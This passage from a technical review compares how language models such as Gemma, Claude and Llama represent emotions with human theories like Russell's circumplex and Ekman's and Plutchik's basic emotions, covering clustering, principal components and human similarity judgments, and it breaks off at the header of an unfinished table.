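Choi and Weber's maps, which use probe accuracy as the distance, cover 20 categories in Gemma 2 9B and 16 in Mistral 7B. To test the maps, they aligned each one with human valence and arousal ratings from ANEW, then shuffled the emotion labels 2,000 times to see how often chance gave as good a fit. The match was significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. In a repeat with Llama 3 70B, it was significant in 34 of 80 layers.

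This is good evidence that the maps contain affective information, but it does not favour a V over a circle. A map that arranged the emotions well by valence and badly by arousal might also pass.

Choi and Weber's evidence for a bend comes from Isomap, a method that measures distance through chains of near neighbours rather than in a straight line. Isomap can flatten a bent strip into a line, but a closed ring would have to be cut or folded. They compared Isomap with ordinary scaling on trustworthiness, the extent to which an item's neighbours on the map are its real neighbours (1 is perfect). With one dimension, Isomap improved the median score by 0.161 in Gemma and 0.127 in Mistral. With more dimensions, the difference was generally below 0.03.

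This supports an open curve over a closed ring, but the comparison somewhat favours Isomap because Choi and Weber chose its neighbourhood size to maximise trustworthiness, and ordinary scaling has no such setting. The probe distances may also have helped to create the bend. In Gemma, average probe accuracy was above 90 percent at every layer, so many distances were close to the 100 percent ceiling, and a ceiling can bend a straight line into a horseshoe. Choi and Weber also found a match with ANEW using cosine distance, which avoids this problem, but that comparison does not test for a bend.

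A two-dimensional map also leaves out most of the variation in this data. Twenty categories can span at most 19 dimensions, and the participation ratio in Gemma was about 17, so the categories were almost equally far apart. The V is a small departure from that arrangement. Choi and Weber describe the space as "almost Euclidean" and consider straight-line methods adequate for it.

Choi and Weber found a similar V in the brain recordings of 123 people watching emotional videos. The brain map has only nine categories, one of them neutral, and again includes no emotion like serenity. They say the similarity is not evidence that brains and models encode emotion in the same way.

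The V fits poorly on the longer list of 171 emotions, which is a fairer test. Hollowell found a correlation of only 0.24 between strength of valence and PC2, so the V accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in PC2. *Serene* and *depressed* are both near the calm end of PC2, as Russell would predict.

Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* also reports a curved emotion structure, in Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, gave the model short stories and had it rate six emotions after each sentence. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of each sentence and fitted a curved surface to these states. Each story traces a path on this surface as its mood changes. To compare the model with people, the researchers put a map of the six emotions beside human valence and arousal ratings.

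The two pictures look alike, but Goodfire doesn't report how closely they match. The map comes from UMAP, which preserves near neighbours better than overall shape, and six points are too few to distinguish a ring from a V or a loose cloud. The paths through the stories are more interesting, but they show how the model follows a plot, not whether emotions form a circle.

### Training a model to use a circle

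Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026), in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?*, asked what would happen if they imposed a circle on a model. They published the work at the ACL conference as *Mapping the Circumplex of Affect*. They spaced 12 emotion categories evenly around a circle based on Russell's, added one extra layer to each of six existing models, and trained it on texts labelled with those emotions. For two texts with representations a and b, whose emotions are an angle Δθ apart on the circle, the training penalised

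(a · b − cos Δθ)²

The representations all had length 1, so a · b is the cosine of the angle between a and b. For comparison, they also trained the models only to push different emotions apart, with no preferred arrangement.

The table gives two scores, averaged over four datasets, for the version of the extra layer designed to work on a sphere. The first, separation, ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well automatic clusters match the emotion labels. The second, circle match, is the correlation between distances in the model and distances on the circle.

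| Model | Before training | Trained to separate emotions | Trained on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | 0.34 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.09 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.71 |

Circle training made the models match the circle much better but separate the emotions less well. The loss of separation was small for mE5, a model for comparing texts, and large for Llama. The circular versions also kept their accuracy when Yamauchi and Aizawa compressed them to a few dimensions, and they did about as well as the others when there were few emotions to distinguish.

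The scores before training give limited evidence about whether models arrange emotions in a circle without being trained to. The two text-comparison models match the circle moderately well, and Llama matches it poorly. Much of the moderate match is probably due to valence, because the circle distances include a penalty between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. A model that separated only those two groups would still match the circle to some degree.

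Twelve emotions evenly spaced on a circle are each 30 degrees from their neighbours, whereas in a space with many dimensions every pair can be about 90 degrees apart. With 171 emotions, neighbours on the circle would be only about 2 degrees apart. In Gemma 2 27B, even the vectors for the near-synonyms *afraid* and *scared* are about 9 degrees apart (cosine 0.987).

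## Do emotions fall into groups like Ekman's or Plutchik's?

Anger, fear and joy each have a recognisable group in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemma 2 27B. Sadness and disgust do not, and surprise has one only in Gemma. These groups are weak evidence for basic-emotion theory, because k-means would have divided the emotions into ten groups even if there were no gaps between them.

### Ten groups in two models

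Sofroniew and colleagues tried several numbers of groups for Claude and published the result for ten. Hollowell kept ten for Gemma so that the two models could be compared. The table shows where the members of each Claude group fall in Gemma.

| Group in Claude | Where the same emotions fall in Gemma |
|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy (20) | Exuberant Joy 20 |
| Peaceful Contentment (9) | Hopeful Serenity 9 |
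| Compassionate Gratitude (15) | Compassionate Warmth 7, Hopeful Serenity 7, Low Mood and Depletion 1 |
| Playful Amusement (2) | Exuberant Joy 2 |
| Competitive Pride (9) | Contemptuous Vigilance 6, Exuberant Joy 2, Compassionate Warmth 1 |
| Vigilant Suspicion (3) | Contemptuous Vigilance 2, Fear and Overwhelm 1 |
| Hostile Anger (25) | Hostile Anger 17, Contemptuous Vigilance 7, Guilt and Self-Reproach 1 |
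| Fear and Overwhelm (41) | Fear and Overwhelm 27, Stunned Astonishment 11, Guilt and Self-Reproach 3 |
| Despair and Shame (32) | Low Mood and Depletion 21, Guilt and Self-Reproach 10, Stunned Astonishment 1 |
| Depleted Disengagement (15) | Low Mood and Depletion 10, Weary Lethargy 4, Fear and Overwhelm 1 |

Joy matches best, since all 20 of Claude's joy words are in Gemma's joy group. All 17 of Gemma's anger words are in Claude's anger group, but Claude's also contains words for contempt and stubbornness, such as *scornful* and *obstinate*, which form a separate group in Gemma.

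### Comparison with Ekman and Plutchik

Ekman's six emotions are all on Plutchik's wheel, which adds trust and anticipation.

| Category | In Claude | In Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Own group | Own group |
| Anger | Own group, with contempt | Own group |
| Fear | Own group, with surprise | Own group |
| Surprise | Inside the fear group | Own group, with awe and confusion |
| Sadness | With guilt, shame and jealousy | With boredom and weariness |
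| Disgust | Inside the fear group | Inside the fear group |
| Trust | No word on the list | No word on the list |
| Anticipation | Only *vigilant*, with suspicion | Only *vigilant*, with contempt |

Sadness is the clearest example of a basic emotion that doesn't form its own group, because the list has plenty of words for it. In Claude, *sad* is in a group with *guilty* and *envious*, while *depressed* is in another with *sleepy* and *lazy*. In Gemma, *sad* and *depressed* share a group that is separate from guilt, but it also contains *bored* and *worn out*.

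The result for disgust is less informative because *disgusted* is the only disgust word among the 171, so k-means had little chance of forming a disgust group. In both models, k-means groups it with *horrified* and *disturbed*, although we might expect it to join contempt. In results from other texts, disgust is closer to anger. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025), a study of seven emotion categories in four small Qwen and Llama models, anger and disgust overlap almost completely in every model.

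The list is also a poor test of Plutchik's two extra categories, trust and anticipation. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (2026) gives their strong forms as admiration and vigilance. Of these four words, only vigilance has a counterpart on the list.

Several groups have no counterpart among the basic emotions. Ekman has one category for happiness, but Claude has separate groups for joy, contentment, gratitude and amusement, and Gemma separates joy, serenity and warmth. Neither theorist treats fatigue as a basic emotion, but it has a group in both models because the list includes *sleepy*, *tired* and *droopy*.

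### How stable the groups are

Gemma's groupings from 50 random starts had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.686 with each other and 0.660 with Claude's grouping. Gemma's published grouping scored 0.547 against Claude's. Because Gemma's groupings match Claude's almost as well, on average, as they match each other, many of the splits in the first table may come from the random start rather than from any difference between the models.

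Hollowell later compared six Gemma 2 models. Agreement between different starts of the same model averaged 0.66 to 0.72, and agreement between models ranged from 0.53 to 0.81.

Besides *infatuated* and *bored*, the emotions that change group most often are *paranoid*, *mortified*, *embarrassed* and *restless*. Most of these are similar to emotions in more than one group. *Embarrassed*, for instance, is grouped with fear in Claude and with guilt in Gemma. *Infatuated* has a cosine of 0.548 with *aroused* and no cosine above 0.28 with any other emotion, so its group depends largely on which group *aroused* is in.

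Hollowell also measured cohesion, the share of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its own group. The average was 0.756. Anger scored 0.95, fear 0.89, warmth 0.58, astonishment 0.45 and fatigue 0.28. Fatigue is a tight group despite its low score. It has only four members, so each can have at most three neighbours from its own group, and the highest possible score is 0.30. Astonishment has twelve members and could have scored 1, so it is the loosest of these five.

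### What would show real boundaries

Even perfectly stable k-means clusters would not prove that a boundary exists between emotions. If 100 points are evenly spaced along a line, k-means with two groups splits them in the middle, and every start gives nearly the same split. A real boundary needs a gap in density, with fewer points between two groups than inside either one. To test for a gap between anger and fear, researchers could take many texts expressing either emotion, or something in between, and plot the distribution of their hidden states along the line from the average for anger to the average for fear. The distribution would have two humps if anger and fear were separate kinds, and one broad hump if they formed a continuum.

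Nobody appears to have published such a test for emotion representations. The 171 emotion vectors are unsuitable because each is an average over 1,200 stories, which hides any overlap between individual stories. A gap between averages could also appear just because the list has no words for the states in between.

The closest study is Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*. They gave 36,308 GoEmotions comments to seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, asked for the emotion in each comment, and ran k-means on the individual hidden states with every number of groups from 2 to 35. They scored each result by its silhouette, which compares a, a comment's average distance to its own group, with b, its average distance to the nearest other group:

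(b − a) / max(a, b)

A silhouette value near 1 means that groups are tight and well separated. In all seven models, the average silhouette was highest with two groups. These largely separated positive from negative comments, with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 percent. If Ekman's six emotions were the strongest divisions, the best number of groups should have been about six, or seven with neutral comments. The result does not prove that there is a gap between positive and negative comments, because a long, continuous cloud of points can also score best when split in two.

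Comments with different labels from the same Ekman family still fell in the same group more often than comments from different families, and this effect was statistically significant in every model. With 28 groups, two comments with the same label fell in the same group 14 to 18 percent of the time. The figure was 5 or 6 percent for different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, and about 3 percent for labels from different families. But anger and disgust also grouped together more often than usual, although they belong to different families. Some of the overlap must come from the labels themselves, since people also find neighbouring categories hard to tell apart in short Reddit comments.

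### Why accurate classification does not show discreteness

A classifier can separate categories accurately even when there is no gap between them. For example, someone with a thermometer can sort days into those above and below 15 degrees without error, although temperature varies continuously. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier needs only a direction along which two emotions differ consistently, even if that direction accounts for very little of the variance.

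Iyer and colleagues found that the comments did not cluster cleanly by emotion in the hidden states, but simple classifiers could still recover much of the information in the 28 labels from those same states.

A map drawn from a classifier's outputs can be especially misleading. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* plots the outputs of probes trained to separate seven emotion categories. The larger models have tight, well-separated clusters and the smallest has broad, overlapping ones, but the gaps partly show how well the training worked.

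### A tree of emotions

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, looked for a hierarchy in what models predict. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing varied emotions, added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probability that a model gave to each of 135 emotion words as the next word. If Y(n, a) is the probability of word a after sentence n, the overlap between two words is

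C(a, b) = Σₙ Y(n, a) Y(n, b)

Emotion a becomes a child of emotion b if b accounts for more than a chosen share t of a's total overlap with all the words, and a accounts for a smaller share of b's total than b does of a's. Suppose *optimism* has a total overlap of 10, including 6 with *joy*, and *joy* has a total of 60. If t is 0.3, *optimism* becomes a child of *joy*, meaning a kind of *joy*, because *joy* accounts for 60 percent of *optimism*'s total and *optimism* accounts for 10 percent of *joy*'s.

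The same overlap of 6 appears in both fractions, so the second condition only requires *joy* to have the larger total. A word can have a large total because its meaning is broad or because the model predicts it often. The rule doesn't separate these cases, so some of the hierarchy may reflect how common the words are.

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced no meaningful tree. The trees for Llama 3.1 became larger and deeper from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, for several values of t. Okawa and colleagues compared the trees with a wheel based on Shaver's hierarchy, not Plutchik's wheel. The 70-billion-parameter model matched this wheel best on two measures, although the 405-billion-parameter model had the most complex tree. The correlation between the number of steps separating two emotions in the tree and their distance on the wheel was 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55 for the three sizes. The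 second measure, based on which emotions share a cluster, gave 0.38, 0.64 and 0.51.

Okawa and colleagues' tree is based on output probabilities. When they applied hierarchical clustering to the hidden states instead, the groups diverged from the psychological ones. They took this as a reason to prefer their tree as a measure of a model's understanding, but it is also evidence against a close match between the geometry of hidden states and Shaver's groups.

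In a separate set of scenarios, Llama 405B named the exact emotion out of 135 only 15.2 percent of the time, but it named one from the correct family, out of Shaver's six, 87.1 percent of the time. Near-synonyms mostly share a family, so confusing them doesn't count as an error when answers are scored by family. Dividing a continuous space into six regions would raise the score in much the same way, so the higher score doesn't show that the families are real divisions.

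The tree cannot test what is most distinctive about Plutchik's wheel, because it has no opposites and gives no recipes for mixing emotions.

### Opposites, intensity and blends

*A Survey on Sentiment and Emotion Analysis for Computational Literary Studies* (2018) reports that critics say the structure of Plutchik's wheel has no empirical support. Joy and sadness, one of Plutchik's four opposed pairs, have a negative cosine in Claude, but any theory with a valence axis predicts that. The opposition between fear and anger is a better test, and the available evidence goes against Plutchik, because *nervous* and *outraged* fall in the same quarter of Gemma's plot. The 171-word list cannot be used to test the other two pairs, which involve trust and anticipation.

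If Plutchik is right about intensity, the vectors for *afraid* and *terrified* should differ only in length. In Gemma, their cosine is 0.933, an angle of about 21 degrees, so their directions are similar but not identical. But length is not a convincing measure of intensity, because Hollowell found that *distressed* and *upset* have some of the shortest vectors and *kind* has one of the longest.

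The first tests of blends used word vectors. *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives* (2019) added vectors for joy words to vectors for trust words, which should give love in Plutchik's scheme. With ordinary word vectors, love's similarity to itself was only 0.10. A projection trained on emotional stories raised it to 0.36. In the projected space, love and its opposite, remorse, had a similarity of −0.19, far from the −1 of exact opposites.

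*Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning* (2021) describes a search for the weighted pair of Plutchik's eight basic emotions that best reproduces each of 24 complex ones.

| Emotion | Best pair | Cosine with the blend |
|---|---|---|
| Furious | 90% angry, 10% trusting | 0.98 |
| Excited | 50% anticipating, 50% joyful | 0.95 |
| Devastated | 90% sad, 10% surprised | 0.93 |
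| Anxious | 50% anticipating, 50% afraid | 0.79 |
| Ashamed | 60% sad, 40% disgusted | 0.17 |
| Embarrassed | 50% disgusted, 50% angry | 0.13 |
| Guilty | 90% sad, 10% trusting | 0.07 |

*Furious* and *devastated* are hardly blends, since one basic emotion makes up nearly all of each, and the trust in *furious* makes little sense. *Excited* and *anxious* are better examples. The failures for guilt, shame and embarrassment are more informative than the successes, because even the best of 28 pairs was not a close match. Hollowell has released Gemma's emotion vectors, so it would be easy to repeat this test on them for blends such as contempt, Plutchik's mixture of disgust and anger.

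*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and Oliveira, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to find separate features in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. To test blends of emotions, the researchers strengthened chosen features while the model wrote a scene, then asked five other language models which emotion the scene expressed. Most of Cowen and Keltner's 27 emotions needed only one feature in Llama. Joy needed two in the main test, one for excitement and one for a reverent, grateful tone. Strengthening both produced joy in all 15 judgements, while strengthening excitement alone produced only excitement. Adoration needed three features, one for romance, one for the same reverent tone, and one for a style that shows feelings without naming them. Together they produced adoration in 12 of 15 judgements.

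These recipes do not support Plutchik's. Joy is one of his basic emotions, but in Llama it was one of only two emotions that seemed to require mixing features. Even in Llama, single features could produce joy when the judges had to choose one emotion from a list of 15, and in Gemma, a single feature produced joy in 10 of 12 judgements. Whether joy counts as a blend therefore depends on the model and on how the researchers judge the result. Llama's recipes also failed on the harder emotions, usually because the combined features pushed the model hard enough to garble the text.

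## Is there structure that human theories do not predict?

In Gemma 2 27B, the first two principal components, which roughly match valence and arousal, explain only 40 percent of the variance among the 171 emotion vectors. Some of the other 60 percent probably reflects distinctions that psychologists already describe, such as dominance, and some comes from details of the stories. Claude also has separate directions for the emotions of different speakers, a distinction found in neither Russell's circle nor Plutchik's wheel.

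### The third component

PC3 holds 11.6 percent of the variance, nearly as much as PC2, but researchers have not agreed on what it means. Part of it is arousal. In Hollowell's data, PC2 alone correlates with human arousal ratings at 0.67, and the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reaches 0.75. If the two components are uncorrelated across the rated emotions, as they are across all 171, then PC3's own correlation with arousal is about

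√(0.75² − 0.67²) ≈ 0.34

That is about 11 percent of the variation in PC3, so most of the component must be something else.

Dominance is the obvious candidate. Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 dataset includes it, but the Claude and Gemma studies used only its pleasure and arousal ratings. Hollowell lists dominance as an open problem and suggests testing it with Mohammad's lexicon, which covers 161 of the 171 emotions. The choice of ratings would matter a lot, because Mohammad's dominance scores correlate with Warriner's at only 0.33.

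PC3 is also uncorrelated with PC1 by construction, so it cannot capture the part of the dominance ratings that overlaps with valence. In Warriner's norms, dominance and valence correlate at 0.717. If PC1 were exactly valence, PC3's correlation with those dominance ratings could be at most about 0.70. A simpler check would be whether PC3 puts anger and fear at opposite ends, as a dominance axis should.

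### A dominance-like axis in smaller models

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *EMOTIONS WHERE ART THOU*, report an axis resembling dominance in Llama 3.1 8B, with similar results for OLMo 2 and Ministral 8B. They used a synthetic dataset of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, with nine labels: anger, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. They averaged the hidden states over each text, subtracted the overall mean and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the same directions as PCA.

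They analysed individual texts, whereas Hollowell analysed one average per emotion. Rewriting the same sentences in several emotions balances topics across emotions, but the texts still differ in topic, which could influence the components.

To name each component, they looked at the order in which the average positions of the emotions fell along it.

| Component | Emotions towards one end | Emotions towards the other end | Proposed meaning |
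|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Happiness, surprise, excitement | Anger, fear | Valence |
| PC2 | Happiness, surprise | Fear, sadness | Dominance |
| PC3 | Excitement, happiness, envy | Anger, fear | Approach or avoidance |
| PC4 | Happiness, neutral | Surprise, fear | Arousal |

The order of the emotions on each component is fairly reliable. Between layers of the base Llama model, the average rank correlation was 0.87 for PC1, 0.83 for PC2 and 0.80 for PC3. PC2's order in the other models correlated with its order in base Llama at 0.78 to 0.86. Unrelated orderings of nine emotions would correlate at about 0.28 on average, even after flipping the axes to match, so PC2 is very unlikely to be an accident of one model.

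The names of the axes are much less secure. Happiness and fear are towards opposite ends of all four axes, so the contrast between them cannot distinguish dominance from valence. Anger would be the most useful emotion for identifying dominance, but Reichman and colleagues leave it out of their argument for PC2. Surprise is also an odd example of feeling in control. On PC3, anger is at the avoidance end, although Plutchik associates it with attack, which is a form of approach. The researchers themselves describe the match with psychological theories as a "surface-level resemblance" and say many components mix several signals.

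If PC2 is dominance, appraisal theory already predicts it. Fontaine and colleagues also found that power explained more variance than arousal in people's ratings of emotion words. Arousal may rank only fourth in Llama because few of the nine labels are calm, so the labels differ little in arousal.

### How many dimensions are there?

Reichman and colleagues call the emotional space low-dimensional, but they kept 50 dimensions when comparing their synthetic sentences with human writing. Choi and Weber describe a diffuse space, with variance spread across many dimensions. They base this on the participation ratio of the eigenvalues from multidimensional scaling, which was about 17 for 20 categories in Gemma 2 9B and between 9 and 14 for 16 categories in Mistral 7B.

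Gemma's figure is close to the maximum of 19, which occurs when every pair of emotions is equally far apart. All 19 eigenvalues are then equal, so the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares is (19λ)² / 19λ² = 19. Choi and Weber measured distance by classifier accuracy, which averaged above 90 percent in Gemma. When classification is nearly perfect, all the distances are similar, however the emotions are really arranged.

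This effect can be large. Suppose 20 emotions lie at equal intervals along a single line, the comments for each are normally distributed around it, and a classifier tells neighbouring emotions apart 90 percent of the time. It would separate emotions two steps apart more than 99 percent of the time and all other pairs almost perfectly. If we treat those accuracies as distances, the participation ratio is about 17.8, even though the emotions differ along only one dimension.

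Choi and Weber also rescaled the accuracies so that chance accuracy counts as a distance of zero, and the ratio stayed high, but rescaling does not remove the ceiling at 100 percent. Mistral's accuracies were lower, averaging about 55 to 89 percent depending on the layer, and its ratio was further below its maximum of 15, as we would expect if the ceiling inflates the ratio.

Sampling noise adds to the problem. The rarest category in Gemma had only 101 usable comments, so any pair that includes it has about 40 comments for testing. At 92 percent accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Choi and Weber say that noise and irrelevant variation would produce the same diffuse spectrum, and they do not claim a definite number of dimensions. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the gap between the first and second eigenvalues was larger than shuffled distances would usually produce,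 which suggests one prominent axis, probably valence.

The variance shares that Hollowell reports for Gemma 2 27B are a better guide, because they come directly from the emotion vectors and have no such ceiling. The first three components leave 48 percent of the variance unexplained. No later component can explain more than PC3's 11.6 percent, so it takes at least five more to account for the rest. These limits put the participation ratio between about 6.4 and 9.6, far below the maximum of 170 but well above 2. The weaker components could include distinctions such as guilt versus shame, along with habits of Claude's storytelling.

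Cowen and Keltner proposed 27 dimensions of human emotion, so a space with many dimensions would fit at least one human theory. But it counts against the idea that valence and arousal describe nearly everything.

### Longer vectors for pleasant emotions

Hollowell found that pleasant emotions tend to have longer vectors. Across the 171 emotions, vector length correlated at 0.41 with position on the valence component, which accounts for about 17 percent of the variation in length. Length had no reliable correlation with arousal (0.15) and only a weak one with distance from the middle of the arousal axis (0.24).

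No theory in the first section predicts this, but part of it results from which emotions are on the list. An emotion vector's length is its distance from the average of all 171 emotions, and 93 of them fall on the unpleasant half of PC1. Positions on PC1 add up to zero, so the 78 pleasant emotions must on average be 1.19 times (93/78) as far from the centre along that axis as the unpleasant ones. A list with more pleasant words could reduce or reverse the difference.

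A vector's length may also reflect how distinctive the stories are. Vague words such as *troubled* and *upset* have short vectors, and Hollowell found that their stories stand out least from ordinary text along those vectors. The stories for *playful*, which has one of the longest vectors, stand out most. Hollowell treats length as a matter of scale, not as a measure of an emotion's strength or importance. Repeating the measurement with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant emotions would show how much of the correlation remains.

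### The speaker's emotion and the other person's

The stories used to extract emotion vectors usually follow one character, but the participants in a conversation may feel different emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They extracted four sets of vectors from Claude, one for each combination of whose emotion was represented (the human's or the assistant's) and whose turn it was.

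The vectors depended on who was speaking, not on which participant was human. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns had nearly the same direction as the vector for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. The vectors for the other participant's emotion also matched each other, whichever participant was speaking. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. Renaming the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave much the same results.

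The two sets of vectors pointed in different directions, but emotions that were close in one set were usually close in the other. Claude therefore seems to have at least two copies of its emotion map. The story vectors are closer to the present-speaker set, so Claude's valence and arousal axes mainly describe that copy.

Because the two emotions were chosen independently, the other-speaker vectors are unlikely to simply represent the present speaker's emotion. They could still partly represent the present speaker's reaction to the other speaker's emotion. People reply to *scared* and *frightened* friends in similar ways, so vectors for typical replies would be arranged much like vectors for the emotions themselves. Sofroniew and colleagues think the other-speaker vectors do partly represent such reactions.

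Theories that map emotions usually leave out whose emotion it is, but research on empathy has long studied how people distinguish another person's feelings from their own. The more unusual result is that the model represents the emotions of Claude's own character in the same way as those of other characters. Sofroniew and colleagues contrast this with human emotion, which people normally experience from a first-person perspective. The contrast is weaker for emotion concepts, since a person can apply the concept of anger to themselves, a friend or a character in a novel.

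Hollowell found another possible sign of social structure in Gemma by searching 47,274 documents for the token with the strongest activation on each of 171 emotion vectors. For 36 of the emotions, that token was the number in an anonymised name such as "NAME_1". Many of these emotions, including *embarrassed*, *humiliated* and *outraged*, concern how one person sees or treats another.

This would fit theories that emphasise relationships between people, but the evidence is weak. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same number in the same document, so the 36 cases are far from independent. Random directions peaked on numbers, punctuation and other tokens with little meaning even more often than the emotion vectors did. The result may have more to do with how the dataset hides names than with emotion.

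### Hidden emotions and lasting moods

People can stay angry while speaking calmly, and their moods can last through a change of subject. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a similar lasting state in Claude. They created dialogues in which an introduction described a character's emotion, then trained a classifier to identify that emotion from the hidden states on the character's turns. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

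| What the character does | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides the emotion | 76% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story | 76% |
| Discusses other people | 83% |

These scores are weaker evidence for a lasting state than they seem, because the classifier did not work on ordinary documents. Its activations on those documents were very weak, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned peculiarities of the training dialogues.

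The same search produced a representation of "deflected emotion", for example when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. Two-axis maps have no separate place for this, but psychologists have studied it for decades. Ekman, for example, wrote about "display rules", the social conventions for when to show or hide a feeling. This representation may mark the contrast between a provoking situation and a calm reply, without representing any underlying anger.

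Other tests suggest that Claude retrieves emotional information when it becomes relevant. In one, a user said that their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then described an anniversary party in the same words either way. In the late layers, a small difference in the *happy* vector's activation persisted through the shared description and became much larger just before Claude's reply. In another test, the text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them. In the later layers, the representation of that person's emotion became active again, while the other person's stayed low.

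A lasting state is important in some human theories, such as Barrett and Russell's account of core affect, a background feeling that continues between distinct emotions. Such a state is less necessary in a language model, because the attention mechanism can draw on earlier parts of the conversation at every new token. Sofroniew and colleagues say a lasting state could still exist in a form their methods would miss, such as a nonlinear pattern or information stored for the attention mechanism.

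## Does the model's emotion space match human judgments of which emotions are alike?

When people and a language model rate the same emotional videos, their patterns of similarity between the videos correlate at up to about 0.56, compared with 0.86 between two groups of people. It is harder to tell whether a model's hidden states match human judgments of similarity, because researchers have mostly compared hidden states with valence and arousal ratings.

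Similarity judgments test more of a model's emotion space than valence ratings do. Suppose people think shame is most like guilt, but a model places it next to fear. All three are unpleasant, so the model could still match the valence ratings perfectly. A list of 26 emotions has 26 valence ratings but 325 pairs, and representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses every pair by correlating the model's table of pairwise similarities with the human one.

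### The human data

Some human data sets record similarity directly. In others, researchers calculate it from ratings.

| Source | Items | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | 28 English words | 34 students sorted them four times |
| Shaver and colleagues | 135 English words | 100 people sorted them |
| Saito and Nakamura | 20 Japanese words | 167 students rated their similarity |
| Cowen and Keltner | 2,185 videos, 34 emotions | 9 to 17 viewers per video |
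| Koide-Majima and colleagues | 550 videos, 80 emotions | 4 viewers per emotion |

The figures for Shaver's study come from *A Commonsense Reasoning Framework for Explanatory Emotion Attribution, Generation and Re-classification* (2021).

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends asking models the same similarity questions as people. It also mentions the psychologist Amos Tversky's objection that human similarity judgments break the rules distances must obey, such as the rule that A is as far from B as B is from A. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* used ordered pairs of emotion words, so its data can show whether people break this rule. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot reproduce a difference between the two orders.

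### The noise ceiling

People disagree about which emotions are alike, so even a perfect model could not match a sample of their judgments exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest match this disagreement allows. Researchers often estimate it by splitting the participants into two halves and correlating the judgments of one half with those of the other.

Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, did this for the 550 videos in the last row of the table. Each of 166 Japanese viewers had rated how strongly every video made them feel one or two of the 80 emotions, with four viewers rating each emotion. The researchers split each emotion's four viewers evenly between two groups. Within each group, they averaged the ratings for each emotion and used the 80 averages to calculate the cosine similarity of each pair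 of videos. The two groups' similarities correlated at 0.859. A viewer who rated two emotions could be in a different group for each, which may have raised this figure slightly.

For a model, the ceiling should be higher than 0.859. That figure compares two noisy halves, but Asanuma and colleagues compared the model with the average of all four viewers, which contains less noise. The standard Spearman–Brown correction gives a rough estimate of the best correlation that a noise-free model could reach:

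√[2 × 0.859 / (1 + 0.859)] ≈ 0.96

The correction matters much more for individual videos. Averaged across the 80 emotions, the two groups' ratings of the same video correlated at only 0.313. The ratings from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, correlated with people's at 0.374. Asanuma and colleagues concluded that Gemini's ratings differ from people's about as much as people's differ from each other's. But by the same formula, a perfect model would have scored about 0.69, well above Gemini's score.

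### Models that rate the same videos

Asanuma and colleagues repeated the comparison on Cowen and Keltner's videos and added two more models, GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Molmo 7B.

| Comparison | Videos | Correlation of similarities | Same video matched | Same category matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of people | 550 | 0.859 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
| People and Gemini | 550 | 0.558 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
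| People and Gemini | 2,184 | 0.555 | 1.7% | 54.6% |
| People and GPT-4.1 | 2,184 | 0.486 | 0.8% | 45.8% |
| People and Molmo | 1,973 | 0.229 | 0.3% | 20.3% |

The last two columns come from Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which pairs up the videos in two maps using only the distances within each map. The categories are ten groups of videos that evoked similar emotions in people. Chance is about 1 percent for the same video and 18 percent for the same category with the 550 videos, and about 0.2 and 16 percent with the larger set.

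Gemini therefore reproduces the broad groups fairly well but the positions of individual videos poorly. The larger set has no human ceiling because Cowen and Keltner published only averages across viewers. Gemini received the whole of each video, while GPT-4.1 and Molmo received six still frames, which could explain part of Gemini's lead. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

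### How much of the match is valence?

A correlation of 0.56 could come largely from a shared split between pleasant and unpleasant videos. To check, researchers can "partial out" valence, meaning that they calculate the correlation that remains once differences in valence are taken into account. Let h and m be the human and model tables of dissimilarities, and v a table of how far apart each pair of videos is in valence. The remaining correlation is

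(r_hm − r_hv r_mv) / √[(1 − r_hv²)(1 − r_mv²)]

where r_hm is the original correlation between the human and model tables, and the other two are their correlations with valence. Asanuma and colleagues don't report the correlations with valence. The next table shows what would remain on the 550 videos for three possible values, assuming that valence is equally important in both tables.

| Correlation of each table with valence | Left between people and Gemini | Left between two groups of people |
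|---|---|---|
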